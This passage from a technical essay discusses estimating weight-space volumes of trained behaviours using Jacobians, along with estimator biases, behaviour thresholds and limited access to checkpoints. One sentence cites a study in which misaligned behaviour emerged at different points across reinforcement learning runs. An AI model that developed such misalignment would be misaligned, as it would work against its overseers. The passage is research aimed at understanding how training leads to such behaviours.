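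The determinant of the Jacobian, det J, is the factor by which training expands or shrinks a small volume of starting weights. If training stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another a hundredfold, a small region ends with a tenth of its original volume. For starting weights θ₀ that lead to final weights θ₁, the log of the density at θ₁ is

log ρ(θ₀) − log ρ(θ₁) − log |det J|

where ρ is the density of the initialisation distribution. The formula assumes that no other starting point leads to the same final weights. By comparing this number between final networks of two kinds, one could estimate the density term without counting runs.

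In the digit network, training left about 3,000 of the 4,810 directions almost unchanged, stretched about 500 and shrank about 750. Changing the final weights along the unchanged directions had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary digits but did affect predictions for images with inverted colours or random noise. If some behaviour depended only on these directions, the density term would be zero and volume alone would determine the behaviour. This suggests that volume could matter most on unfamiliar inputs, although SGD and the posterior agreed less on the degraded photographs that Izmailov and colleagues tested. Nobody knows whether large transformers have so many unchanged directions, and even if they do, weight decay would shrink the weights along them.

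Calculating the full Jacobian is impossible for a large model. Belrose and Scherlis needed hundreds of processor-days to analyse the Jacobian of a network with 61,706 weights, and the Jacobian of a seven-billion-weight model would have 4.9 × 10^19 entries. The Jacobian of an adapter with 8,192 weights would have only 67 million entries, but calculating them would take at least as much compute as 8,192 training runs. For any behaviour with a rate above one in a thousand, doing 3,000 runs and counting how many show the behaviour takes less compute. The Jacobian would be useful for rarer behaviours, especially if approximate methods reduced the compute needed.

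The Jacobian also describes only small changes in the starting weights. Along the direction that training stretched most, the approximation failed once the change reached somewhere between 0.1 and 1. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, two random starts typically differ by about 0.14 along any one direction, which is within that range. Mapping a larger starting region would require moving the starting weights further and training again.

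*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) raises the possibility that some solutions have almost no volume but attract many training runs because the gradients lead toward them. This test could also detect such solutions. The weak version would hold for a pair of behaviours unless the one with less volume had a density advantage large enough to make it more common.

### What could distort the results

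Errors in volume estimates may not cancel when comparing two behaviours. Suppose solution A has a round neighbourhood, and solution B has one of equal volume but with the uneven shape of the earlier ellipsoid example. With 8,192 adapter weights, the basic estimator would be correct for A but underestimate B so much that A would look about 10^7,000 times as large. Preconditioning should reduce this error, but Scherlis and Belrose warn that a sophisticated preconditioner could itself bias the comparison towards one solution, so they always report the unadjusted estimate too. A slower method they suggest, which adds up results from Langevin sampling at a series of temperatures, could serve as a check.

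The results also depend on what counts as the same behaviour. In Yang and Park's experiment, 22% of the models counted as generalising if the threshold was 20.5% accuracy, 5.4% if it was 30%, and 1.1% if it was 40%. Researchers should choose a definition before they see the results and use it for both the counts and the volumes. The choice is easier when behaviours fall into two clear groups, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour began at different points in different reinforcement learning runs of the same model, so the share of misaligned models also depends on when the runs stop.

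Two models can also behave alike but differ after further training. Yang and Park trained a poor model to imitate a good one's predictions on the pretraining text. This raised how often the two chose the same next token from 81% to about 84%, but the poor model still generalised badly after fine-tuning. It improved only when Yang and Park made it copy the good model's internal representations. Sorting models by their predictions alone would have put these two quite different models in the same group.

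Limited access is another obstacle for outside researchers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that repeated runs and intermediate checkpoints are unavailable for most models, with Pythia and OLMo 2 among the exceptions. Even the ten Llama-2-7B runs have no public checkpoints. With open weights, outsiders can repeat fine-tuning and measure volumes, but repeating a large model's pretraining takes a great deal of computing power. If a company sells fine-tuning as a service and keeps the weights private, its customers can count outcomes but not measure volumes.
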